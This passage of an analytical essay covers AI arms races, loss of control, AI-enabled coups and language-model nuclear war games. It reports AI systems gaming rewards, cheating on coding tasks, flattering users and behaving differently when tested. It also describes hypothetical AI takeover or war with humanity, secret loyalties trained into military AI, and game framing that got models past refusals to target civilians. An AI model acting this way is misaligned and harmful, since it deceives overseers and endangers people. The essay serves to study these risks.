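Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know more about each other. At μ = 1 they give these chances of disaster:

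| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Nobody knows the real value of μ, so these figures are not forecasts. At μ = 2, for example, the two bitter rivals would take full precautions if they knew nothing about anyone's capability. But the comparisons show that more teams make the race more dangerous in all these cases, and that less enmity makes it safer. In an arms race, governments that fear subjugation would have an enmity close to 1, which would make the race more dangerous.

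In Armstrong's model, disaster is more likely when teams know their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut precautions to stay ahead. This seems to count against Kreps's proposal that rivals should let each other observe their progress. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model, by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold back. The results probably differ because Armstrong's teams choose their safety only once, whereas firms that can watch each other over time can slow down together. A long race between governments is more like the newer model, in which firms can keep racing forever if the risk of disaster is low, but not if it is high. Governments might therefore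 race hardest if they underestimated the danger.

People also take risks for reasons that these models leave out. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and a higher immediate payoff but added to a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. The paper concludes that unsafe choices can come from early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, as well as from a person's attitude to risk. The risk in the game fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI disaster could also harm people who had been careful. Someone who cared only about their own losses would therefore have even less reason to hold back.

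Miles Brundage, in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, gave evidence in 2025 that AI companies were already cutting corners. Outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks to examine a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. He doubted that better testing explained the change, because companies would then have fixed more of the known faults before release. Yet OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and users reported that Anthropic's Claude Code cheated on programming problems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stated in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if other companies did.

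Brundage expects the same pressure to affect armed forces. Slow procurement and a preference for human control would delay them for a while, but they would eventually find it intolerable to be more cautious than their rivals. He still thinks common safety standards are possible, since neither the United States nor China would benefit if the other lost control of its AI.

### Evidence from 2026

Whether hurried development would lead to loss of control depends partly on how well today's methods work. Rendall and colleagues report that AI systems have knowingly broken rules to obtain the rewards they were trained to seek. They cite three incident reports from 2026, two of them about OpenAI's agents and the incident involving Hugging Face. This evidence is more worrying than older examples of simple programs exploiting a badly written rule, because these systems were advanced. But breaking rules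 to complete a task is far from trying to take over a country.

Rendall and colleagues also point out that leading models can often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes change their behaviour. This would be a serious problem for an army. If an AI commander obeyed its orders in all of 1,000 exercises, a standard statistical rule would let the army be 95% confident that it would disobey less than 0.3% of the time. But the rule works only if the exercises are a fair sample of real situations, and an AI that could tell an exercise from a war might behave differently in the war.

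### If people and AI became enemies

If people realised they were losing control, they might still be strong enough to fight. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's bargaining theory to AI systems that are about as powerful as humanity, have goals that conflict with humanity's and can anticipate what people will do. As with states, some deal would normally leave both sides better off than a war.

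Goldstein thinks there is a significant chance they would fail to make such a deal. They might disagree about who would win, because no such war has ever happened and nobody knows how to estimate an AI's chance of victory from its test scores. People might also be overconfident because they are used to thinking of AI as a tool, and might then reject any deal the AI would accept.

AI would probably also be growing stronger, which would put humanity in the position of a declining state tempted to attack early. The most obvious compromises could make this worse, because letting the AI improve itself a little would make it stronger in the next dispute, and an off switch, if the AI accepted one, would make it weaker. Rendall and colleagues warn that both sides might have a reason to strike first even if both preferred to cooperate.

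Such a war would also be hard to limit. Goldstein gives an example in which each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if neither does. If only one shows restraint, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Restraint is therefore worthwhile only if a side thinks the other is more than 50% likely to show it too. Human enemies can sometimes reach that level of trust because both have civilians and cities to lose. An AI might have neither, and its data centres might be inside human cities.

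Goldstein suggests measuring AI capabilities better and limiting how fast they grow. He also suggests giving AI systems property rights, a place in democratic institutions, or even a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that they would have more to lose from war. These last ideas look risky for military AI, because an AI that already directed a country's forces would have weapons and a chain of command, whereas Goldstein has to explain how scattered AI systems might organise well enough to fight. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that more freedom could give AI systems less reason to deceive people but could also make a takeover easier. Limiting the pace of improvement doesn't have this drawback, and it would give people more time to negotiate, since AI might be humanity's equal for only a few weeks in an intelligence explosion.

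### Armies that cannot refuse

Perfectly obedient AI would avoid all these dangers but create another by removing an old restraint on rulers. Rulers have always needed people to carry out orders to attack civilians or arrest a parliament. When hard-line Soviet officials tried to seize power in August 1991, the KGB's special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Even when nobody refuses, a ruler who is unsure of the army has to keep soldiers and officials reasonably content. This protection is unreliable, since many armies have fired on crowds, but it makes repression riskier for the person who orders it.

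Soldiers may refuse to fire because they have relatives in the crowd or think the regime is about to fall, and one unit's refusal can encourage others. Thousands of machines running the same software would all obey or all refuse, and their designers could make sure they obeyed. AI could also replace officials who might leak or delay a plan. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a regime could store a copy of a perfectly loyal AI and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies, so that loyalty would never fade. AI surveillance could also find opponents before they organised.

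### Who could seize power

*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group might gain such a force. A head of government could openly commission military AI that obeyed one person instead of the law. An elected leader could use it to stay in office after losing an election, a form of "self-coup". Insiders at an AI company could instead train a secret loyalty into a system that the armed forces later bought. The army would seem to work normally until the insiders gave a signal. A few people with sole access to AI far better than anyone else's might also use it to plan a coup or break into military networks.

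MacAskill and Moorhouse describe similar routes and add foreign attackers. A successful cyberattack could give an attacker control of an automated army, whereas bombing would only destroy it. Large robotic forces might help to defend against rogue AI, but they would also be more attractive to plotters. A leading company could even build a new army if its robots could build more robots quickly enough. A government would probably notice the factories but might not realise what they were for if the robots looked like civilian machines.

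Progress on alignment could make a coup more likely. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that as long as nobody knows how to control a powerful AI, even a reckless person who wants to rule the world has a reason to wait. Once a reliable method exists, the people most eager to use it may be those who want power most and worry least about the risks. The resulting AI would serve its creator's goals, which could be very different from most people's.

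An attempted coup could also lead to loss of control over the AI. A commenter on a forum discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power for them and could not easily use other people to keep it in check. A misaligned AI could then keep the power for itself. If the AI handed power to the plotters, the commenter notes, that would suggest alignment was working, but everyone else would still live under a dictatorship.

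### Safeguards against a coup

One safeguard is to build military AI that refuses unlawful orders. This could restore the protection that soldiers provide when they refuse such orders, and perhaps improve on it, because no copy would give in to fear or bribery. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also recommend that outsiders check AI systems for secret loyalties and that no single person control the most capable ones.

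An AI that refuses unlawful orders would offer little protection against a ruler who could change the law or declare an emergency. Plotters could also divide a coup into orders that looked innocent, such as moving some units to the capital and shutting down a telephone network for repairs. Anyone who could retrain the AI could remove the refusal. Retraining should therefore need the approval of several institutions, such as the government, the legislature and a court. But the AI's engineers would still have to enforce that rule, and they might be among the plotters.

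The safeguard could also fail in war. An enemy might feed the AI false evidence that a legitimate order was illegal, so that it refused to defend the country. Its commanders would find it hard to tell whether it was obeying the law or escaping their control. One solution would be to let the AI refuse an order and report it to a court or legislature, but not let it resist being switched off. A ruler could still switch it off and use a more obedient system, but if the report got through, other people would at least know what had happened.

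A simpler safeguard is to keep enough human soldiers and police at home to stop a coup. This need not weaken the forces that face foreign enemies, but those forces could march on the capital, and the human soldiers might be unable to stop them. Inspections for secret loyalties would help only if inspectors could thoroughly examine the country's most secret weapon, and each additional inspector could leak its weaknesses to an enemy.

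## Whether superhuman AI would be decisive against a nuclear power

The hope of peace through a lead in AI and the fear of preventive war both assume that superhuman AI could overpower a country with nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner believes it could. Fearon, whose bargaining theory explains how such a shift in power might start a war, thinks AI is unlikely to cause one between well-prepared nuclear states.

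### Why wealth and better armies are not enough

In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, a chapter in the 2025 volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that even if AI made one country vastly richer, that country could not safely invade a nuclear power that kept the ability to retaliate. He follows the strategist Thomas Schelling in arguing that nuclear weapons changed war mainly because a state can use them on its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea, for example, has a tiny economy and fewer than half as many people as South Korea. Before 1945, such a country would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. Today North Korea can deter an invasion on its own, and the far larger American arsenal has not made it give up its weapons.

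He compares great-power conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which depend on size and skill. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side may win if it cares more about the outcome. A government would accept a very high risk to ensure its own survival but a much lower one over a remote border area. AI could therefore help a country win limited disputes even if that country could not conquer its rival. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, likewise told 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence does not end coercion or the risk of war.

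To win more than that, a state would have to destroy or disable almost all of its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could fire them, or intercept almost everything the rival fired. Some writers expect AI to make this possible. A blog post by pimpale, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, argues that AI-assisted research could make a disarming strike practical.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

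Missile submarines and truck-mounted missiles survive by hiding. AI could make hiding harder by combining faint signals from many sensors and by helping scientists invent better ones. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress. The last of the twelve Columbia-class submarines that the United States plans to build would not yet have been deployed, but the science would already be fifty years ahead of what planners could have expected by the end of that submarine's service life.

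The example concerns the speed of research and doesn't establish that a century of research would make submarines detectable. Better magnetic sensors might make them detectable, but would need new superconducting materials. When the paper appeared, AI had shown promise in the search for these materials but had produced no confirmed breakthrough.

Fearon expects a threatened state to respond. It could keep more bombers in the air, build decoys and move its launchers unpredictably. He repeats a suggestion that missile submarines could move to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy navies, though a lake is a much smaller area to search than an ocean. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that might wait on the seabed, apparently in part because Russia worries about American missile defence.

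The attacker also has to destroy nearly everything at once. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each. If the outcomes are independent, it destroys all 100 only 37% of the time. If the country also has 900 convincing decoys on the roads, the attacker would have to attack 1,000 targets to achieve even those odds. But the outcomes may not be independent, because a new kind of sensor might find every launcher or miss them all. The attacker could then have close to a 99% chance of complete success, but it would struggle to know this beforehand. Fearon stresses that nobody can rehearse an attack with thousands of uncertain steps against a real enemy, so even a superhuman AI could not reliably estimate the odds.

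Deception would add to the uncertainty. Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argue in *Military Deception* that technologies for misleading an enemy are outpacing those that were supposed to reveal the whole battlefield. In their full essay in *War on the Rocks*, they describe "fog of war machines", automated planners that feed misleading data to an enemy's sensors. An army might also add signs of being fake to its genuine radio traffic, so that the enemy could not learn what real traffic looks like.

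*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND report, develops this idea. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the report notes that combining data from many sensors is "NP-hard", which means that no known method solves every case quickly as the problem grows. This limit is weaker than it sounds, because an attacker needs only good answers to the cases that arise, and approximate methods often find them. The report's better argument is that even a superintelligence cannot analyse information it doesn't have.

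On land, the finder's costs probably rise faster than the hider's, since a decoy truck is cheap compared with constant surveillance and a weapon ready to hit it within minutes. At sea, this could reverse. Searching an ocean is very expensive now, but a submarine fleet takes decades to replace, so if there were a breakthrough in detection, the hider would have to spend more than the finder until it had moved its weapons elsewhere.

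### Stopping the missiles

A missile shield would have to stop only the weapons that survived a first strike. Suppose a country has 400 warheads, an attack destroys 95% of them, and the shield stops 90% of the rest. Two would still get through. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, thinks that even one could do intolerable damage, and that rational leaders would therefore almost never attempt a disarming strike. The country under threat could also double its arsenal, and four would then get through.

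AI might design a much better missile defense, but Fearon lists several ways to get around one. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys can travel with them. If no missile could get through, a government might smuggle weapons into its rival's territory in advance. Fearon doubts that AI could guarantee preventing this without something close to universal mind control.

The costs of defence therefore rise faster than the costs of retaliation, because the defender has to close every route while the other side needs only one that works. CNAS's *The AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025) reports that China is already building up its nuclear arsenal, and a larger arsenal can more easily overwhelm a shield. But these responses are dangerous. A weapon hidden abroad could fall into the wrong hands, and Fearon accepts that an arms race to restore the ability to retaliate could increase the risk of war.

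### Disabling command systems

An attacker might instead leave the weapons intact and cut them off from the people who give the orders. This could become possible first, because it might need only software. Fearon would protect command systems by "air-gapping" them, or physically separating them from outside networks. Crews could also load target information before launch, so that a missile needed no later contact. Where radio is unavoidable, sender and receiver could use random code tables printed on paper. Mathematics can't break a random code that is never reused, so these tables would protect messages even if AI found new mathematical ways to break other encryption, as Pruet and colleagues worry it could.

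Weisiger goes further and says AI has no reliable way past an air gap. That is too confident if it means nothing can get across. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian plant that was not connected to the internet, probably after somebody carried it in on a portable drive. An AI could also try to deceive or blackmail the officers who run the system, and Fearon admits he doesn't know what could be done if it became good enough at this.

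Even a successful attack on communications might disrupt them for only hours or days. The attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered. Delaney considers a more direct method, using swarms of tiny drones to temporarily block the launch mechanisms, but thinks dozens of warheads might still be usable afterwards.

Isolation costs little compared with the harm it prevents, although AI makes each attempt to break in cheaper. The larger drawback is that isolation could make accidental war more likely, because a government that feared losing contact with its forces might let local commanders fire without further orders.

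### Weapons nobody has thought of

All of these countermeasures address attacks that people can already imagine. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* considers it "certainly possible" that superintelligence would produce a "wonder weapon" that could outperform every enemy system, and quotes a comparison with the conquistadors' advantage over the Aztecs. Pruet and colleagues note that past advances have also come unexpectedly, including the quantum methods for breaking encryption and the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

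Fearon compares this style of argument to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. When somebody proposes that AI could build a perfect missile shield, he answers that weapons can arrive in other ways. When they propose that AI would detect those too, he answers, "That would really be something." He argues that if AI can do anything physics allows, racing to build it makes little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with it. In that case, he says, the rational policy would be to destroy all such research everywhere.

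He thinks it is more useful to ask what a superintelligence could not do. It could not send anything faster than light. It could not predict which way a general will attack if the general decides by tossing a coin in private, because it would lack the information. It also could not predict whether a war between the United States and China in some future year would become nuclear, because too many small events would affect the result.

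An AI might not need to overcome these limits on prediction. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that human brains must learn regularities in the world for people to have reached the moon and survived in Antarctica, and that software could learn them too. Choosing a nuclear launcher's route by coin toss would keep an enemy from guessing the route, but a sensor that could follow the launcher anywhere would still reveal its location.

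The argument from unforeseeable weapons proves that nobody can put the chance of a disarming strike at zero, because a list of defences against known attacks cannot cover unknown ones. But it doesn't prove that such a weapon exists, that an AI would find it before a rival learned what was happening, or that its owners would trust it enough to risk their own cities. Superintelligence might equally discover unforeseen ways to hide weapons. The comparison with the Aztecs also leaves out the central difficulty of retaliation, since the Aztecs had no way to strike back at Spain.

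The weak point in Fearon's case is time. He repeatedly answers a new threat with a countermeasure the other side could build, and he acknowledges that in conventional war the defender would need time to build it. If AI compressed decades of weapons research into a few years, a country might know what countermeasure it needed but not have it ready. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, adds that what leaders believe about AI matters more for peace than what it can do.

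### Why a perfect general can still lose

Weisiger doubts that superior intelligence would be decisive even in ordinary fighting, because each side tries to be unpredictable. If a defender puts its reserves behind one of two mountain passes at random, even the cleverest attacker picks the weak pass only half the time. Germany's successful plan to defeat France in 1940 was a gamble, because French and British commanders could have cut off the attacking army if they had recognised the plan sooner. An AI might have identified the best plan available to Germany, but that plan could still have failed.

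Weisiger also expects early military AI to have blind spots that opponents would look for and exploit. He thinks that firepower limits what any plan can achieve. An army that gathers for a breakthrough becomes an easy target, while a defender can spread out, hide and give up land to gain time. AI could find the way through such a defence with the fewest losses, but those losses might still be heavy. In Ukraine, both sides have countered drones with electronic jamming and simple nets.

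Randomness limits how often an attacker guesses correctly, but AI could increase what the attacker gains from a correct guess. A sufficiently fast army might attack through both passes. Pruet and colleagues also describe how a small improvement in planning could make a large difference. Some moves in war look attractive until one thinks far enough ahead to see that they lead into a trap. If a trap closes on the ninth step, a side that can look ten steps ahead will see it, but a side that can look only eight steps ahead will not. This could change a campaign that depends on manoeuvre, but it would matter less against a missile submarine that only has to stay hidden.

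Numbers can also defeat quality, as the RAND report shows with Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the time of the First World War:

fighting strength = quality of each unit × (number of units)²

In an example that ScienceBlog reports, 300 robotic jets fight 950 simpler drones, and each jet is nine times as deadly as a drone. Each side's strength is its aircraft's relative deadliness multiplied by the square of their number, which gives the jets 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones 950², or 902,500. The drones win, with about 300 left. The report estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a fairly simple robotic fighter, so 950 of the robotic fighters would cost about as much as 202 J-20s. The formula assumes that every aircraft can fire at every enemy, which rarely happens, but it suggests that a country with the less deadly design could win by building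 about three times as many aircraft.

The report's other findings also suggest that AI would not favour the attacker in every kind of fighting. AI could help programmers write code with fewer weaknesses, which would benefit cyber defenders most. However, an enemy who took over a defensive AI could gain control of a whole network. The report also predicts that commanders will still set goals and let local units decide how to reach them, because those units know things that headquarters does not.

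Victory would also leave political problems. Weisiger points out that the United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted. He thinks people who suspected AI propaganda behind an occupier's messages might resist more strongly. These points are good reason to doubt that a conquest would be easy to hold, but they are less reassuring about an attacker who wanted only to destroy a rival's AI or armed forces.

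### From invention to armed force

A new weapon affects the balance of power only after somebody has built it in quantity and taught an army to use it. Fearon imagines an AI that works out how to make drone swarms far more effective. Engineers would still have to set up factories, and they and military officers would each have to make thousands of decisions before the swarms were useful in battle. People would disagree about many of these decisions and hide information from one another. He therefore expects the largest military benefit to go to whichever country uses AI to reform its defence industry, which he thinks depends more on government and society than on the AI. Weisiger adds that a modern battlefield destroys equipment so quickly that an AI-directed army could fight only as fast as its factories replaced its losses.

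Pruet and colleagues found similar concerns when they interviewed senior figures in national security, science and economics. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, said AI's effect depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it, and compared an army that can't absorb it to someone at a feast with a wired jaw. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who directed the Pentagon's AI centre, said decision-makers were torn between claims that AI would end the human race and claims that it couldn't add four-digit numbers. None of those interviewed claimed to know what would happen. Their experience is good evidence about how slowly armed forces change today, but weaker evidence about a future in which AI does much of the procurement.

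A leading country may also lose its advantage to imitators, as China hopes with its "fast follow" plan. Mueller suggests that China might even be content to let the United States reach AGI first, expecting to use the technology more effectively. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control a private laboratory's AI.

AI could shorten a country's technological lead by helping rivals rediscover its secrets without stealing them. Britain's signals intelligence agency invented public-key cryptography, a way to send secret messages without first sharing a key, and kept it hidden for years before others published it. Pruet and colleagues use this example to show that a sufficiently capable mind can rediscover a technical secret, and they expect that AI might do so too. But they add that an AI might make discoveries inside a data centre, where outsiders could see almost nothing.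 The spread of technology protects a rival only if the rival learns what it needs to copy or defend against before the leader has used it.

For these reasons, a lead in AI may not become a lead in power. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, a 2026 think-tank report, leaves the outcome open and describes how Washington or Beijing could lose influence as well as gain it. Pruet and colleagues mention that a country could invest too heavily in the wrong kind of AI and fall behind one that chose better.

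### How the answer depends on the lead

A country with a lead of a few months would have better software and better plans but few new weapons. Its rival would still have submarines at sea and mobile launchers on the road. The only plausible way to disarm the rival in that time would be to disable its command systems and then destroy its forces with older weapons before communications returned. Superhuman AI is therefore very unlikely to be decisive against a large nuclear power this early.

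An exercise could change that judgement by testing whether an AI, starting from outside, could disable a faithful copy of an isolated command system and keep it disabled long enough for a physical attack to finish. Breaking into ordinary military networks would be much weaker evidence. If successive generations of the best models failed, sceptics would have more reason for confidence. Governments would probably keep either result secret.

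A lead of several years would give a country time to build and deploy some of what its AI designed. The result would depend on whether it could do so faster than its rival could adapt. Pruet and colleagues distinguish gradual progress, which leaves the weaker side time to respond, from abrupt progress, which may not. A two-year lead would probably be too short to build a full missile shield but might be enough for a new network of sensors if the scientific breakthrough came early.

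The best evidence that superhuman AI would be decisive would come from the leader's own navy. If a sensor network could follow that navy's submarines for months while their crews used every decoy and evasive tactic they had, Fearon's confidence in hiding would be much harder to defend. A second sign would be a complicated new weapon going from design to thousands of working copies in about a year. A decisive advantage would look less likely if a rival could cheaply defeat each new sensor within months.

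Fearon's argument is hardest to defend if the leading country is also going through an industrial explosion. Robots that built robot factories might keep doubling a country's industrial output, as MacAskill and Moorhouse describe. The side with cheaper countermeasures could then still lose, because its rival could outspend it. Suppose a shield costs ten times as much as the missiles and decoys needed to defeat it, and two rivals start with equal industries. If the leader's output doubles every year while its rival's stays the same, the leader can cover the extra cost after about three years and four months, or after about ten months if its output doubles every three months.

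This calculation assumes that a good enough shield is possible at some price. Fearon's examples of other delivery routes suggest that it may not be, since more interceptors do nothing against a weapon already hidden near its target. But an economy a thousand times larger than any today might be able to afford to search every ship and watch every stretch of coast. North Korea, Fearon's main example, already deters countries with far larger economies, so greater wealth alone would not defeat his argument. The richer country would have to be able to use that wealth to block every delivery route or destroy the weapons before launch.

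Decisive superiority over a nuclear power would be believable if observers saw factories reproduce themselves with little human labour and double their output in a year or less, and also saw a shield repeatedly stop a realistic attack planned by an independent team free to choose its decoys and routes. The factories would probably come first, and a rival could see the mines, power stations and construction sites from space while it still had time to respond or attack.

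## How AI systems behave in war games and in war

Even if no AI could disarm a nuclear power, leaders in a crisis might ask one for advice. Kreps and others hope its advice would be calmer and better informed than a human staff's. Nobody can test this on superhuman AI yet, but researchers have put language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in charge of imaginary countries in crisis. Armed forces have also begun to use such models in real wars.

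### The first experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) let eight copies of one model govern eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country could choose among 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and a separate model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, which began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack, and ran each combination ten times.

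Every model built up its armed forces in all three scenarios, although it could have disarmed. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat launched nuclear weapons in 0.1–0.2% of their actions, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never did. A version of GPT-4 without safety training launched them in about 7% of its actions and once gave the reason, "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues suggest that models may pick up a bias from academic writing on war, which deals more with how conflicts grow than with how they end.

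No people played this game, so it could not show whether people would have been more peaceful. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China with no nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive. According to the literature review *AI in War and by the Military*, the models resembled the experts overall but differed on key actions, and their choices changed with the framing of the scenario.

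### Nuclear crises between newer models

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the Cold War superpowers. The models played 21 games, totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move and announced its intended move. It then chose its real action from a 30-step ladder, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once. Occasionally an accident pushed a nuclear move further up the ladder, and only the side that made the move knew it was an accident.

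In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times, an accident escalated an already extreme move by GPT-5.2. The models could choose from eight kinds of concession, but none ever did. After one side threatened to use nuclear weapons or used them, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

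The models mostly discussed nuclear weapons as tools. Payne suggests that their lack of fear may be part of the problem, because intense fear influenced both Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis. Models could also acknowledge their own limits without becoming careful. Claude once wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, and threatened a strategic nuclear attack in the same turn.

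Sound reasoning about an opponent could also lead to a wrong prediction at a decisive moment. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost every one it played against another model. In games with a deadline, it used nuclear weapons every time and won 75%. On the last turn of one game, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would only mobilise its conventional forces, because GPT-5.2 had so often failed to carry out its threats. GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign instead.

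The rules explain some of this. Each turn, the side that escalates further gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough gain wins the game. Nuclear fighting wears down both sides' forces, but none of the victory conditions depends on how many people die. A model that conceded would therefore usually lose territory, whereas a real leader might save millions of lives by conceding. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and that the scenarios varied along with the deadlines, so other differences between the scenarios might have changed GPT-5.2's behaviour.

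### How far the game decides the result

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) set up a border crisis between two nuclear powers and let the AI players choose their own goals and describe their moves freely. The players avoided war, and did so again when League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. But when they explicitly told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. This suggests that the orders matter more than the model, although League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They can't tell whether the open goals or the free choice of moves explains why their first games were so much more peaceful than Payne's.

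The language a model reasons in can affect its decisions as much as its orders do. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country facing an opponent that could not retaliate. Touchent told them that their leaders expected to win, and a launch always guaranteed victory. Each model decided 30 times in each condition. In the scenario where its side was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched 40% of the time with an English prompt and never with a Japanese one. Its Japanese reasoning often mentioned the human toll, although the prompt did not.

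Touchent then told the same model which language to reason in. With an English prompt, it launched 93% of the time when told to write out its analysis in English and 37% when told to do so in Japanese. Worryingly, the instruction to analyse the problem in English also more than doubled the original launch rate of 40%, so more deliberate reasoning did not make the model more cautious. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most cases whatever the language.

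The largest test had much less alarming results on nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026; presented in Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench*, 3 December 2026) gave eight models 151 problems in nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. On the escalation problems, a model had to choose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. The models chose nuclear threats far more often, in 8–22% of answers depending on the model.

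The answers were unstable, however. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same escalation question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases, and in 24% it chose both nuclear and non-nuclear options. A government could ask several times and take the most common answer, but consistent answers are not necessarily cautious. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models and also chose nuclear use most often.

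The models' choices also depended on which country they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Differences in nuclear doctrine could explain this without prejudice, and some models cited China's policy of not using nuclear weapons first. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) informally tested a conventional strike, for which that explanation is weaker. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had to decide whether to kill 1,000 enemy civilians to save 1,000 of its own. It struck in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American and in 27 of 32 when they were Chinese. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern.

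These experiments do not show whether newer models escalate more or less than older ones, because none of them put old and new models through the same test. GPT-5.2 took part in three of the experiments, and its behaviour varied enormously:

| Experiment | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Crisis with no deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | Crisis with a deadline | 100% of games |
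| Touchent | Told to win, no retaliation possible | 93–100% of answers |
| Jensen and colleagues | One multiple-choice question | Under 2% of answers |

A government might think the model safe if it looked only at the last result, but reckless if it looked only at Touchent's. The comparison is rough, since a game contains many decisions and a multiple-choice question only one. Still, it makes any general claim that AI is hawkish or calm hard to defend.

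### Why a game may not predict conduct in war

A model that knows it is playing a game may launch because it expects nobody to die. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes. Game framing had a similar effect in Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), which tested more recent models, including GPT-6 Astra. The researchers showed the models aerial pictures from drones and satellites and asked them to pick out people and targets. The models usually did so, and they often chose civilians as targets. Models that refused complied after the researchers led them to think it was a game.

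Results like these could exaggerate how violent a model would be in a real war, but they also reveal a weakness that somebody could exploit there. If calling a task a game makes a model do things it would otherwise refuse to do, a commander could use this to get it to carry out an unlawful order, and an enemy who could feed it false information might use it too. Rendall and colleagues cite extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate leading models.

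War games have a further problem when a language model also determines what happens next, as one did in the experiment by Rivera and colleagues. If that model treats every threat as the start of a crisis, every threat in the game will start one. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, calls this "escalation-through-adjudication" and argues that no game played with language models should guide policy without evidence of safety that others can check. Matlin would use the games as stress tests, which can expose a fault but cannot show that a system is safe.

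Human war games have some of the same faults. League and Dawson observe that these games encourage players to take action more than real life does, and that organisers rarely run them often enough for reliable statistics. Models could at least play the same game thousands of times while researchers changed one feature at a time.

### Escalation at machine speed

An AI that only gives advice leaves people some time to disagree with it, but two armed systems that react directly to each other may not. Suppose one country's automated air defence detects an approaching drone and jams its signals. The other country's system treats jamming as the start of an attack and fires at the jammer, and the air defence fires back at the launcher. The two countries are then exchanging fire because both systems followed their instructions, without anyone having decided to start a war.

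A simple model shows why speed matters. If each side answers with r times the force it has just faced, then after n responses:

force = initial force × r^n

If r is 1.2 and the systems respond every two seconds, the force grows about 237-fold in a minute, after 30 responses. If r is 0.8, the exchange almost dies out in the same time. People who responded once an hour would take 30 hours to make as many responses, and could decide to answer more mildly during that time. The escalation results from the rule for responding rather than from speed, but speed leaves no time to correct a badly chosen rule.

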